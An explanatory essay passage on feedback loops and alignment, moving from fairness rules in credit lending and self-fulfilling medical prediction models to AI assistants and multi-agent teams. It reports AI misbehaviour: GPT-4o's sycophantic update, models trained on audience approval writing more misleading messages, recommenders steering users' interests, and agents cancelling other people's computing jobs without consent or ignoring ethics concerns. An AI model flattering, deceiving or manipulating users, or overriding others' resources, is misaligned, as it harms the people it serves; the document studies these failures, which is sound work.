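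In their experiments, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150. A loan therefore raises a person's expected score only if they have more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. The lender needs better odds than that, because it can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment.

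The table applies these numbers to an invented group of 100 people.

| People | Chance of repaying | Expected change for each person who gets a loan | Group's average change if the lender approves everyone down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 20 | 70% | +7.5 | +12 |
| 40 | 50% | −37.5 | −3 |
| 20 | 30% | −82.5 | −19.5 |

With a cut-off at a 70% chance of repaying, 40 people get loans. On average, 32 repay and eight default, so the group gains 32 × 75 − 8 × 150 = 1,200 points, or 12 per member. With a cut-off at 50%, 80 people get loans, and on average 52 repay and 28 default. The group loses 300 points, or three per member, even though most of its borrowers repaid.

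Liu and colleagues plot the average change against the approval rate and call the result the *outcome curve*. For this group, the curve starts at zero, where the lender refuses everyone. It climbs to 10.5 at an approval rate of 20% and peaks at 12 at 40%. It then falls, crossing zero at 72% and ending at −19.5 at 100%. The curve bends downwards because the lender approves the safest people first, so each further loan goes to someone less likely to repay.

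A lender that maximizes profit stops at 20%. This forgoes some possible improvement but does no active harm, and Liu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the lender needs better odds than the borrower does. Between 20% and 44%, the group's average score rises more than it would under profit maximization. Between 44% and 72%, it still rises, but by less than under profit maximization.

### Equal approval rates and equal opportunity

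A lender trying to be fair might approve too many people in a group. One common fairness rule, *demographic parity*, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Another, *equal opportunity*, requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. The lender then earns as much as it can while following whichever rule it uses.

Equal approval rates can harm the disadvantaged group when it is small. The lender must use one rate for both groups, and a small group has little effect on total profit, so the lender chooses a rate close to the most profitable one for the larger group. If the common rate is 80%, the disadvantaged group in the table loses three points on average.

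Equal opportunity often leads to more cautious lending, but it can also lead to too much lending, and sometimes it reduces lending to the group it is meant to help. Suppose 30 of 100 people in one group have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 70 have a 5% chance. A profit-maximizing lender approves the 30 and reaches 89% of those who would repay. In a second group, 50 people have a 95% chance and 50 have a 60% chance. The lender approves the first 50 and reaches only 61% of those who would repay. To equalize these rates, as equal opportunity requires, the lender may refuse some safe borrowers in the first group, which already had the lower approval rate.

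Liu and colleagues tried the rules on a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. They compared Black and non-Hispanic white people, weighted as 18% and 82% of the population.

When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score, while profit maximization and equal opportunity had similar effects on the group and did not lower its average. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three rules lowered the average. Such a lender approves only applicants with at least a 91% chance of repaying, so it turns away many people who would gain from a loan on average, and a rule that makes it approve more of them can help them. For white borrowers, both fairness rules mainly reduced the lender's profit.

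The scores and repayment rates are real, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions. The result also depends on whether the lender measures scores correctly. Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules are more likely to help when the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores and therefore lends the group too little.

A credit score is also only a stand-in for what matters to the borrower. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) separates the ethical goal of this work, the long-term well-being of disadvantaged groups, from the score that represents it mathematically. Well-being and the score can move in opposite directions. The invented lender's 100 borrowers with Dev's record were $525 worse off on average, yet with Liu and colleagues' numbers their average score would rise by about 14 points.

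If a lender can predict the effect of its loans, it does not need an indirect rule. Liu and colleagues suggest maximizing the disadvantaged group's average gain, subject to a limit on how much profit the lender gives up. If each repaid loan earns 1 and each default loses 4, the 20 safest loans in the table's group earn 10 in total, and the next 20 lose 10. A lender willing to give up half its profit would approve 30 people and raise the group's average score by 11.25 points. Reaching the peak of 12 points would cost the lender all its profit on the group.

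### What happens over several rounds

Liu and colleagues follow borrowers through one round of lending. They justify this by arguing that designers usually re-evaluate a system after some period, and that over longer periods the economy may matter more than the lender's choices. Their model has only approvals and refusals, so it leaves out the effect of expensive loans. Refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged, so the harm of a wrongful refusal appears only as a widening gap between groups. A group's average score can also rise while some members' scores fall sharply.

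Researchers have mostly used simulations to study what happens next. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues extended the same lending problem to many rounds. Google Research's *ML-fairness-gym*, a post about their simulation software, reports that enforcing equal opportunity in every round did not produce it over the whole run. To see how this can happen, suppose the lender approves 50% of would-be repayers in both groups in the first round and 90% in the second. If group A has 100 would-be repayers in each round, while group B has 100 in the first and 300 in the second, the lender approves 70% of group A's overall and 80% of group B's.

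Narrowing the gap in approval rates may also leave the gap in credit scores unchanged. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) simulated several lending cycles. A fairness rule brought approval rates closer together, but the weaker group's credit scores barely improved with or without the rule.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) ran 768 versions of the lending problem with different lending rules, costs of default and score changes. The gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants grew by more than 5% on average in about 45% of the versions, and by at least 10% in about 17%. The choice between profit maximization and equal opportunity accounted for about 76% of the variation in the largest increase, and profit maximization gave the smaller increases. But *FairSense* measured how much the gap grew from its starting point, so a rule that began with a small gap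 could score badly even if its gap remained the smaller of the two. The result therefore does not show that profit maximization leaves the groups more equal.

Most such simulations assume that people keep applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff and colleagues object that applicants may give up on a lender they consider unfair, and that decisions about some people can influence what others do.

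A more generous rule can also do better in a later round. Valdrighi and colleagues gave their simulated lender a second aim besides profit: lowering the refusal rate of whichever group it refused more often. Repayment added 75 points to an applicant's score, default removed 150 and refusal removed 50. With the cut-off for white applicants unchanged, lowering the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 reduced the lender's losses in the next round, because some of the new borrowers repaid and became safer customers. When the second aim was to make refusal rates equal, the lender also refused more white applicants, and its losses were lowest if it ignored that aim. A lower refusal rate doesn't guarantee that a group is better off, since some of the newly accepted people default.

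A lender that never tries a more generous rule may never discover that it would be profitable. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models two banks and two groups of borrowers who are equally profitable on average. Each bank must keep its chance of a large loss below a set limit. Suppose a loan returns $5 on average and the mainstream bank accepts at most a 5% chance of losing more than $20. If returns follow a bell curve, it can lend only to groups whose returns have a standard deviation of $15.20 or less. The minority group's true standard deviation is $12, but the bank believes it is $18, so it refuses the whole group and never collects the data that would correct its mistake. The other bank, a *subprime* lender, charges more. If it earns $10 on average, it can accept a standard deviation of up to $18.20, so it lends to the group at the higher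 rate.

Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that a limited subsidy can end the trap by covering part of the bank's possible losses until it has seen enough repayments. Their result is theoretical, but they cite evidence that Black and Hispanic borrowers in the US are concentrated at high-cost lenders even when their credit records are good.

### Medical models that stay accurate while patients do worse

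In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours because the model predicts they will live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited.

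With 100 patients of each kind, the numbers might look like this. The last column shows how often the model ranks a survivor above a non-survivor, counting ties as half.

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 71% |

Twenty more people die, and the model appears to have improved. It ranks patients better because the difference between the two groups has grown.

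The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a simple setting, in which the model uses one feature with two values and the mix of patients stays the same. Before deployment, doctors treated either everyone or no one, and afterwards they treat only one of the two groups. If they treat the group with the better predicted outcome, and the treatment never makes anyone's outlook worse, the model ranks patients at least as well as it did before. Deployment does harm if a group that benefited from the treatment stops getting it, or if a group that the treatment hurts starts getting it. In the researchers' simulations, harmful deployments could raise the ranking measure by more than ten percentage points without unusually large treatment effects.

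The same improvement in ranking can also occur when patients benefit. If the hospital had treated no one before and then began treating one group successfully, the ranking could improve because more of that group survived. Judging whether a change in accuracy is good or bad therefore requires knowing what doctors did before.

"Accurate" here refers only to ranking. The hospital's model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive, so a calibration test would reveal the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed any group's outcome, because either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment made no difference.

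Retraining removes this warning. A model fitted to the new records would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would keep withholding treatment. The model's estimates would be calibrated and stable, but they would reflect the 20 extra deaths. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. If doctors stop offering the machine to patients whom a model gives less than a 10% chance of survival, they may not notice when better technology makes the treatment worthwhile for that group.

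### How far the medical result applies to loans

The result does not apply directly to approvals and refusals, because a hospital can see what happens to untreated patients, while a lender can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It fits prices better, if a low interest rate is treated as the treatment. Suppose a lender charges everyone 8%, then raises the rate to 24% for 100 risky borrowers and keeps it at 8% for 100 safe ones. Four of the safe borrowers default both before and after the change. Of the risky ones, 20 would default at 8% and 36 do at 24%, as in the earlier example. The model's rate of correct rankings rises from 69% to 75%, but the higher price has caused 16 defaults.

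Real lending breaks several of the theorem's conditions. Lenders use many features and many prices, changing the price also changes who applies, and even US lenders with a single house rate did not treat all applicants alike. The size of the harm depends on how many defaults a higher price causes, and the randomized interest rates in South Africa gave only weak evidence that higher prices cause defaults. Still, the theorem gives reason not to treat a good ranking as evidence that a pricing rule is harmless.

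Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomized trial as the best test. It gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients with those of other caregivers. A lender could similarly introduce a pricing rule at randomly chosen branches and compare what happens to applicants there and at other branches, including applicants who get no loan.

### Choosing what to hold the lender to

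Each of the targets in the table is defensible, and a lender can meet any one of them while missing another.

| Target | What an auditor would measure | How a lender could meet it and still miss another |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's profit | earnings after defaults | charge prices that leave borrowers worse off |
| Borrowers' later position | their finances, compared with those of similar people without the loan | make loans that lose money |
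| Equality between groups | gaps in approvals or in later outcomes | refuse more people in the better-off group |
| Legal requirements | whether creditworthiness explains price differences between protected groups | charge a price that matches the risk but also adds to it |

*Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *equal treatment* in a single decision from *equal impact*, which it defines by each person's average result over many decisions. A lender that offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted gives them equal treatment, but people in a lower-income group may default more often on such a large loan and then be unable to borrow again. A limit of three times a person's salary treats the groups differently, yet it may let more of the lower-income group repay and build a credit history.

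US law sets a narrower target. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, the law bars lenders from using race and gender, and also bars neutral-looking practices that produce unjustified disparities. Courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification, and have rejected the defence that a lender was following market forces. A price that matches a borrower's risk would therefore probably be lawful even if the price itself had raised the risk, although courts have not yet ruled on pricing by algorithm. The law may also forbid lenders from pursuing equality through separate cut-offs for each race, which the fairness rules in the simulations generally require.

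### Whether the model should answer for welfare

The lender's developers could reply that their job is to predict, and that whoever sets the cut-off or the price is responsible for the borrowers' welfare. There is a good case for this division of work. A lender that wants to help borrowers needs accurate estimates as much as one that wants only profit, and drawing Liu and colleagues' outcome curve requires knowing each person's chance of repaying. Distorting the estimates to protect borrowers under one pricing rule could hurt them under another.

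On this division, the misalignment in Liu and colleagues' experiment lies in the lending rule. All three rules used the same scores, but only the rule requiring equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score. The remedy is therefore to change the rule and keep the model.

This division of responsibility fails if the estimate includes the effect of the decision, as with the 36% risk of default, which was correct only at 24% interest. The developers would then have to predict the risk at each interest rate the lender might charge. They also take on part of the responsibility for borrowers' welfare if they train the model to minimize performative risk, because that objective can favour models that steer borrowers.

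If the developers are responsible for borrowers' welfare as well as the model's accuracy, a model that leads to harm is itself misaligned, and they should change its training objective. But to judge this, they need to know how the lender will use the model, and the same model may not be misaligned when another lender uses it.

Simulations by She and colleagues, who treat the model and the decision maker as separate components, show that where a problem lies depends heavily on what one measures. In lending, they measured the gap in approvals and found that the decision rule mattered most, though they did not compare different kinds of predictive model. They also simulated a system that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction. There, they measured unfairness as the gap between men's and women's average risk scores, which come straight from the model. The choice between two kinds of model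 explained about 97% of the variation in that gap, and the threshold at which doctors acted on a score hardly mattered.

A lender can also divide the work so that nobody is responsible for the borrowers. For the 100 people with Dev's record, the developers meet their target of accurate estimates and the pricing staff meet their target of profit. Neither team would find the borrowers' loss by checking its work against its own target.

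## Applying the same checks to AI assistants and groups of agents

Much of the lending case carries over to AI assistants. A developer trains a model on past records, puts it to use, collects new records and trains again, so the new data can depend on the earlier model. Users' reactions can become training data and change the next model, much as repayment records change a lender's. Using an assistant can also change what people want from it, which changes the alignment target. Lending has no close counterpart to this, because a default counts as a default whatever the borrower thinks of it. When several models work together, the group can do things that none of them would do alone, as the lender's two teams did.

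### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because of its *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

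OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well on several *reward signals*. These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

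Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.62. At 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.68. Both signals still measure something useful, and only their weights have changed.

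Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

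The A/B test had real users, a real product and the complete scaffold, so it came much closer than a benchmark to testing the deployed system. It failed because it measured approval, which flattery increases.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the scaffold first, editing the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began changing the parameters by restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

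This model could be called misaligned without hindsight because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made this point the day before the rollback (Fortune, 2025). The cause is less certain, since OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. Fortune also reports that a hacker compared the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that might have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt as a remedy, so the two would have differed whatever the cause.

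The episode also covers only part of a feedback loop. Reactions to ChatGPT influenced an update, but OpenAI withdrew that update before reactions to it could influence the next one.

### Training on an audience's choices

An experiment can isolate the effect of training on approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write product sales pitches, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini, each with a different biography, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In the variant shown below, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They used GPT-4o to check whether the finished messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

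| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training made the models more persuasive and, in five of the six rows, less truthful, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, make the two effects look more closely linked than they are, because the abstract pairs numbers from different training methods.

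Most of the increases are also small. Each task's test set had 1,024 items. If each model wrote one message per item, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is very unlikely to be chance. Llama's false posts fell, so audiences don't always reward falsehood.

El and Zou checked one of the gains with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive to humans, but the participants said only which pitch would make them more likely to buy. The simulated audience was also fixed throughout training, so the models adapted to its tastes but could not change them.

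### An incentive to change the user

Real audiences do change, so a recommender system, like a lender, can also improve its score by making people easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a change can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

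Their simplest experiment shows when a program will learn to exploit such a shift. In each round, the program guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. However, guessing more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing 0 for both gives an average squared loss of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number raises its loss to about 1.25 but removes the loss on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

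Programs did not learn this trick under ordinary training, because each step reduces only the current round's loss, and guessing 0.5 increases it. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains several copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs trained this way often learned the trick, because the method favours copies that are doing well now, including those whose earlier guesses made their current task easier. The loss function was the same in both cases, so an auditor who read only the training objective would have missed the difference.

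In a simulated news service, population-based training also produced recommenders that changed users' interests earlier and by more. The researchers tried moving the copies between environments so that no copy could benefit from its own past influence. This worked in the guessing game but not in the news simulation.

These are toy experiments, and users' interests could shift in the simulation only because the researchers built it that way. But companies could plausibly select assistants in a similar way. If a company repeatedly kept whichever version of its assistant brought people back most often, and influencing users brought them back, the company would be selecting for that influence even if no single training step rewarded it.

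### When earlier and later preferences disagree

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses small mathematical models to study which preferences an assistant should satisfy when it can change what someone wants. In one model, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Each exposure to conspiracy content scores −100 under his original preferences and +100 under his new ones. A system that maximizes his total score, judging each step by the preferences he has at that step, will convert him if it has at least three steps, because the later gains outweigh the first loss.

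A similar case involves flattery. Eva is writing a novel and asks an assistant for comments every week. At first she wants criticism, so she values a week of candid comments at +1 and a week of praise at −1. One week of praise changes her preferences, and from then on she values praise at +2 and candid comments at −1. If she never gets praise, her preferences stay the same. The table shows the total value over ten weeks.

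| Preferences used to judge the assistant | Ten weeks of candid comments | Ten weeks of praise |
|---|---|---|
| those Eva started with | +10 | −10 |
| those she has after being praised | −10 | +20 |
| whichever she has that week | +10 | +17 |

The flattering assistant is misaligned with Eva's earlier preferences, and the candid one is misaligned with her later preferences. An assistant trained to maximize her satisfaction each week would flatter her, and after the first week she would be sincerely pleased with it.

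Carroll and colleagues point out that going by a person's original preferences, as we might in Eva's case, can prevent people from changing their minds for good reasons. A therapy chatbot that stuck to a client's first wishes might go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought. Looking only one week ahead would favour candour in Eva's case, but short-sighted systems can also favour clickbait, which wins a website clicks today and loses its readers' trust later.

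A stricter rule would let an assistant act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no assistant. If having no assistant counts as 0, both of Eva's options break this rule because each has a negative total under one set of preferences, so she would get no comments on her novel. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

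We can't tell from the numbers alone which preferences should count. If "praise" in the table were "running" and the assistant were a fitness coach, the same figures would describe someone who hated exercise at first and came to love it. Many people would call that good coaching. The two cases differ in whether the influence was legitimate, which is a moral judgement that the model's mathematics doesn't include.

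Großmann uses the term *performative target shift* for the general problem that an AI system's actions can change the preferences and values people later use to evaluate it. This goes beyond performative prediction, in which deployment changes the data but the loss function stays fixed. Großmann's example is that wide use of AI might gradually make society more willing to let AI systems act independently.

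So far, this has been argued but not observed. Großmann gives a hypothetical example, and Carroll and colleagues present no human data. The withdrawal of GPT-4o showed that approval can reward flattery, but OpenAI did not report whether the flattery changed what anyone wanted. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate, but that is a change in what people believe rather than in what they want, and it did not involve an AI assistant.

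A direct test would randomly assign people a flattering or a candid assistant, then ask them months later what they want from an assistant. Even a clear difference between the groups would change the alignment target only if the developer based that target on users' current preferences. At OpenAI, a target based on thumbs-up ratings would have changed with users' preferences, while the Model Spec would have stayed the same until someone rewrote it.

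### Teams that share a goal

Developers increasingly divide a task among several *agents*, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams that used the same model. Two tasks were software projects. The other ten were consulting proposals based on cases in which US federal agencies had punished companies. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. The mortgage lender Countrywide had pursued the same goal through discriminatory lending, which led to a large settlement.

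With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' work scored higher for business value and lower for ethics than the single agents' work. In the consulting tasks, the researchers measured ethics by adherence to the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the single agents' proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 and the teams' proposals 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but that explained only about a fifth of the gap in the automated scores.

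The transcripts suggest how the teams went wrong. Agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, tended not to consider ethics. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored them and stopped including them in emails.

The gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 in a news task. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap, but this is weak evidence that their teams behaved well, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly for ethics even when working alone and GPT-5 mini had trouble following the format for sending emails.

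Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, examined the two software tasks more closely by comparing a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. They used five Claude models and usually ran each arrangement about 30 times. In the hospital task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

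The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 of those cases would cost at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. Staying within the budget would mean treating at most 14 people, so the agents had to choose between keeping to the budget and saving more lives.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent did, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In the other task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted how a team would do on one task from the model's capability or its result on the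 other.

### Why the teams did worse

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the hospital gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Coders in a team often checked only their own part of the program, and those who noticed missed sepsis cases were less likely to fix them. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only four points higher after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

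That adjustment can't prove what caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign those behaviours at random. They got better evidence by changing how the team was organized. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Results improved most when the manager wrote a document of the safety requirements and made one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file. On the hospital task, this brought teams up to the level of single agents. On the news task, it helped most models, but teams of Opus 4.6 remained eight points behind, and the link with diffusion of responsibility was weaker.

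The model's parameters were the same in every arrangement. The safety lead and the document changed only the deployed system, so a developer could fix much of this failure without retraining.

### Agents that work for different people

Agents serving different users may also interact. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several people shared a limited resource. Either a single agent acted for everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives results for three of the four settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

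| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| full clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, groups of people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person in each group made a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

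Many of these failures look more like bad coordination than bad motives. In the group orders, another agent had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but in a third to a half of cases the message was not yet in that agent's context when it paid. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

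Other behaviour is harder to excuse. Agents using OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen often cancelled or cut back other people's computing jobs without their consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher for the group as a whole, so a target based on total value would reward conduct that the people affected would object to. Claude agents made unfounded claims about people in more than half of the group orders. Claude Opus 5, one of the two models whose agents were being examined, judged those claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

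Even sensible agents can do badly as a group if they all think alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a driving experiment in which AI agents responded to a shared warning by persistently avoiding the emptier road. Human drivers varied more and used the roads more evenly. The average journey took less than an hour for 129 of the 240 human participants and for none of the agents.

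*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) comes closest to separating the group's behavior from that of its members. Nine agents had to divide themselves between shared services. In some groups every agent received the same random number, and in others each received a different one. With two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, but the groups with different numbers completed more requests. A record of how often the average agent picked each service would not have revealed this difference, which depended on whether the agents made the same choice at the same time.

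### Aligned parts, misaligned whole

Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", meaning that a group of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned. Großmann draws a similar conclusion and uses it to argue that testing individual models can never be enough. To prove by example that aligned agents can form a misaligned group, a study would need agents that each meet some target and a group of those same agents that fails it.

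None of these studies has such an example, and Großmann concedes that none of the group research he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The single agents in the consulting tasks scored 0.72 with human raters, so they fell short of that standard too. In the hospital task, every possible program failed at least one of the two stated goals. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the aligned one, which is a reasonable target when a missed case is fatal, but it doesn't show that the agent was perfectly aligned.

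It is also unclear what counts as a part. The single agent had the whole hospital task, while a coder in the team had one-eighth of the program. If the coder's target, y, is to finish the assigned piece, the coder may be aligned while the team fails, but then the team has a different y. If the target for both is to catch sepsis cases, a coder who notices missed patients and does nothing is not aligned in that setting, even if the same model behaves well alone.

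The traffic experiment suggests that a true example is possible. Avoiding a road after a warning is a plausible choice for any one agent, and the harm comes from everyone making it. But each agent had repeated chances to notice that its journeys were slow, so a critic could blame them individually for failing to adapt.

There is much better support for the weaker conclusion that good behaviour by a model working alone does not establish that a team built from it will behave well. This is also the conclusion a developer needs. The hospital task shows it directly, because the share of sepsis cases caught fell by more than 50 percentage points while the model's parameters stayed the same. But teams are not always worse. The clinic agents with better instructions outperformed the single agent, and for some models and tasks the gap was close to zero.

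### No single outcome to score

Lending is easier to study than conversation because a loan has an outcome everyone can recognize, repayment or default. Performative risk, stability and optimality all depend on a loss calculated from such an outcome.

Some language-model systems fit the framework. Gao and colleagues applied it to a *router*, which chooses which language model handles each request and learns from the answers its choices produce. Their router has a defined loss, so they could calculate a stable version and the uncertainty around it, as with a lending model. Researchers could also score the sepsis program, because they knew which patients were ill.

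An ordinary conversation with an assistant has no outcome equivalent to loan repayment. Suppose someone asks whether to leave their job. The developer could record whether they clicked thumbs-up, whether they came back the next day, whether the answer was accurate, or whether they were glad of their decision a year later. These measures can conflict, and the advice may also have changed what would make the person glad. A weighted mixture of reward signals, like OpenAI's, can combine such measures into a single number, but somebody has to choose the weights. A model that is stable under one set of weights may not be under another, so knowing that retraining no longer changes a model is even less informative for an assistant than for a credit score.

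A lender can't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, but an AI assistant's developer can easily generate two answers to the same question and ask people which they prefer. This shows how people react to an answer the assistant would not have given, but only their immediate reaction. To learn whether candid or flattering advice leaves people better off after a year, the developer would have to decide beforehand what "better off" means, then give different people different assistants for a year.

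Fast feedback makes these checks harder to apply to AI assistants. Credit-score developers usually wait 18 to 24 months to see whether borrowers default, while an assistant's developer can get a user's thumbs-up within seconds. The developer can therefore retrain the assistant many times on users' first reactions before anyone knows how its advice turned out.

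## Staged release, monitoring and responsibility

A company can't know a model's long-run effects before using it, but it can limit how many people the model affects while it finds out. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users over two days, so the update had reached everyone before the company understood the problem. Lenders have even more reason to introduce models slowly, since they wait about two years to learn who has defaulted.

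### A release in six steps

Suppose the invented lender has retrained its model and wants to use the new version with its existing price rule. It could proceed like this:

1. State the claim and its scope. The lender claims that the new version, used with the price rule for car loans in one region, will not raise two-year defaults by two percentage points or more.
2. Fix the target before the release. If the lender also promises that borrowers will be no worse off, it must decide now how to measure their finances.
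3. Release the new version to a random share of applicants, using a lottery to assign each person to the old or new version.
4. Compare outcomes for everyone in the lottery. This includes applicants who got no loan, because the two versions may refuse or deter different people.
5. Set a rule for stopping. It should specify a number, the dates for checking it, and a person with authority to switch the new version off.
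6. Repeat the trial after each retraining or change to the price rule, because either one produces a system that nobody has tested.

The last step is hard to carry out. Credit-score developers retrain every couple of years, so the result of a two-year trial may arrive just as they are replacing the model. The developer of an AI assistant may have released many versions by then. A partial solution is to keep a small random group on the old version through several retrainings. Comparing this group with everyone else shows the combined effect of the later versions, but not the effect of each one. The group also misses any improvements in the meantime.

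### How many borrowers the trial needs

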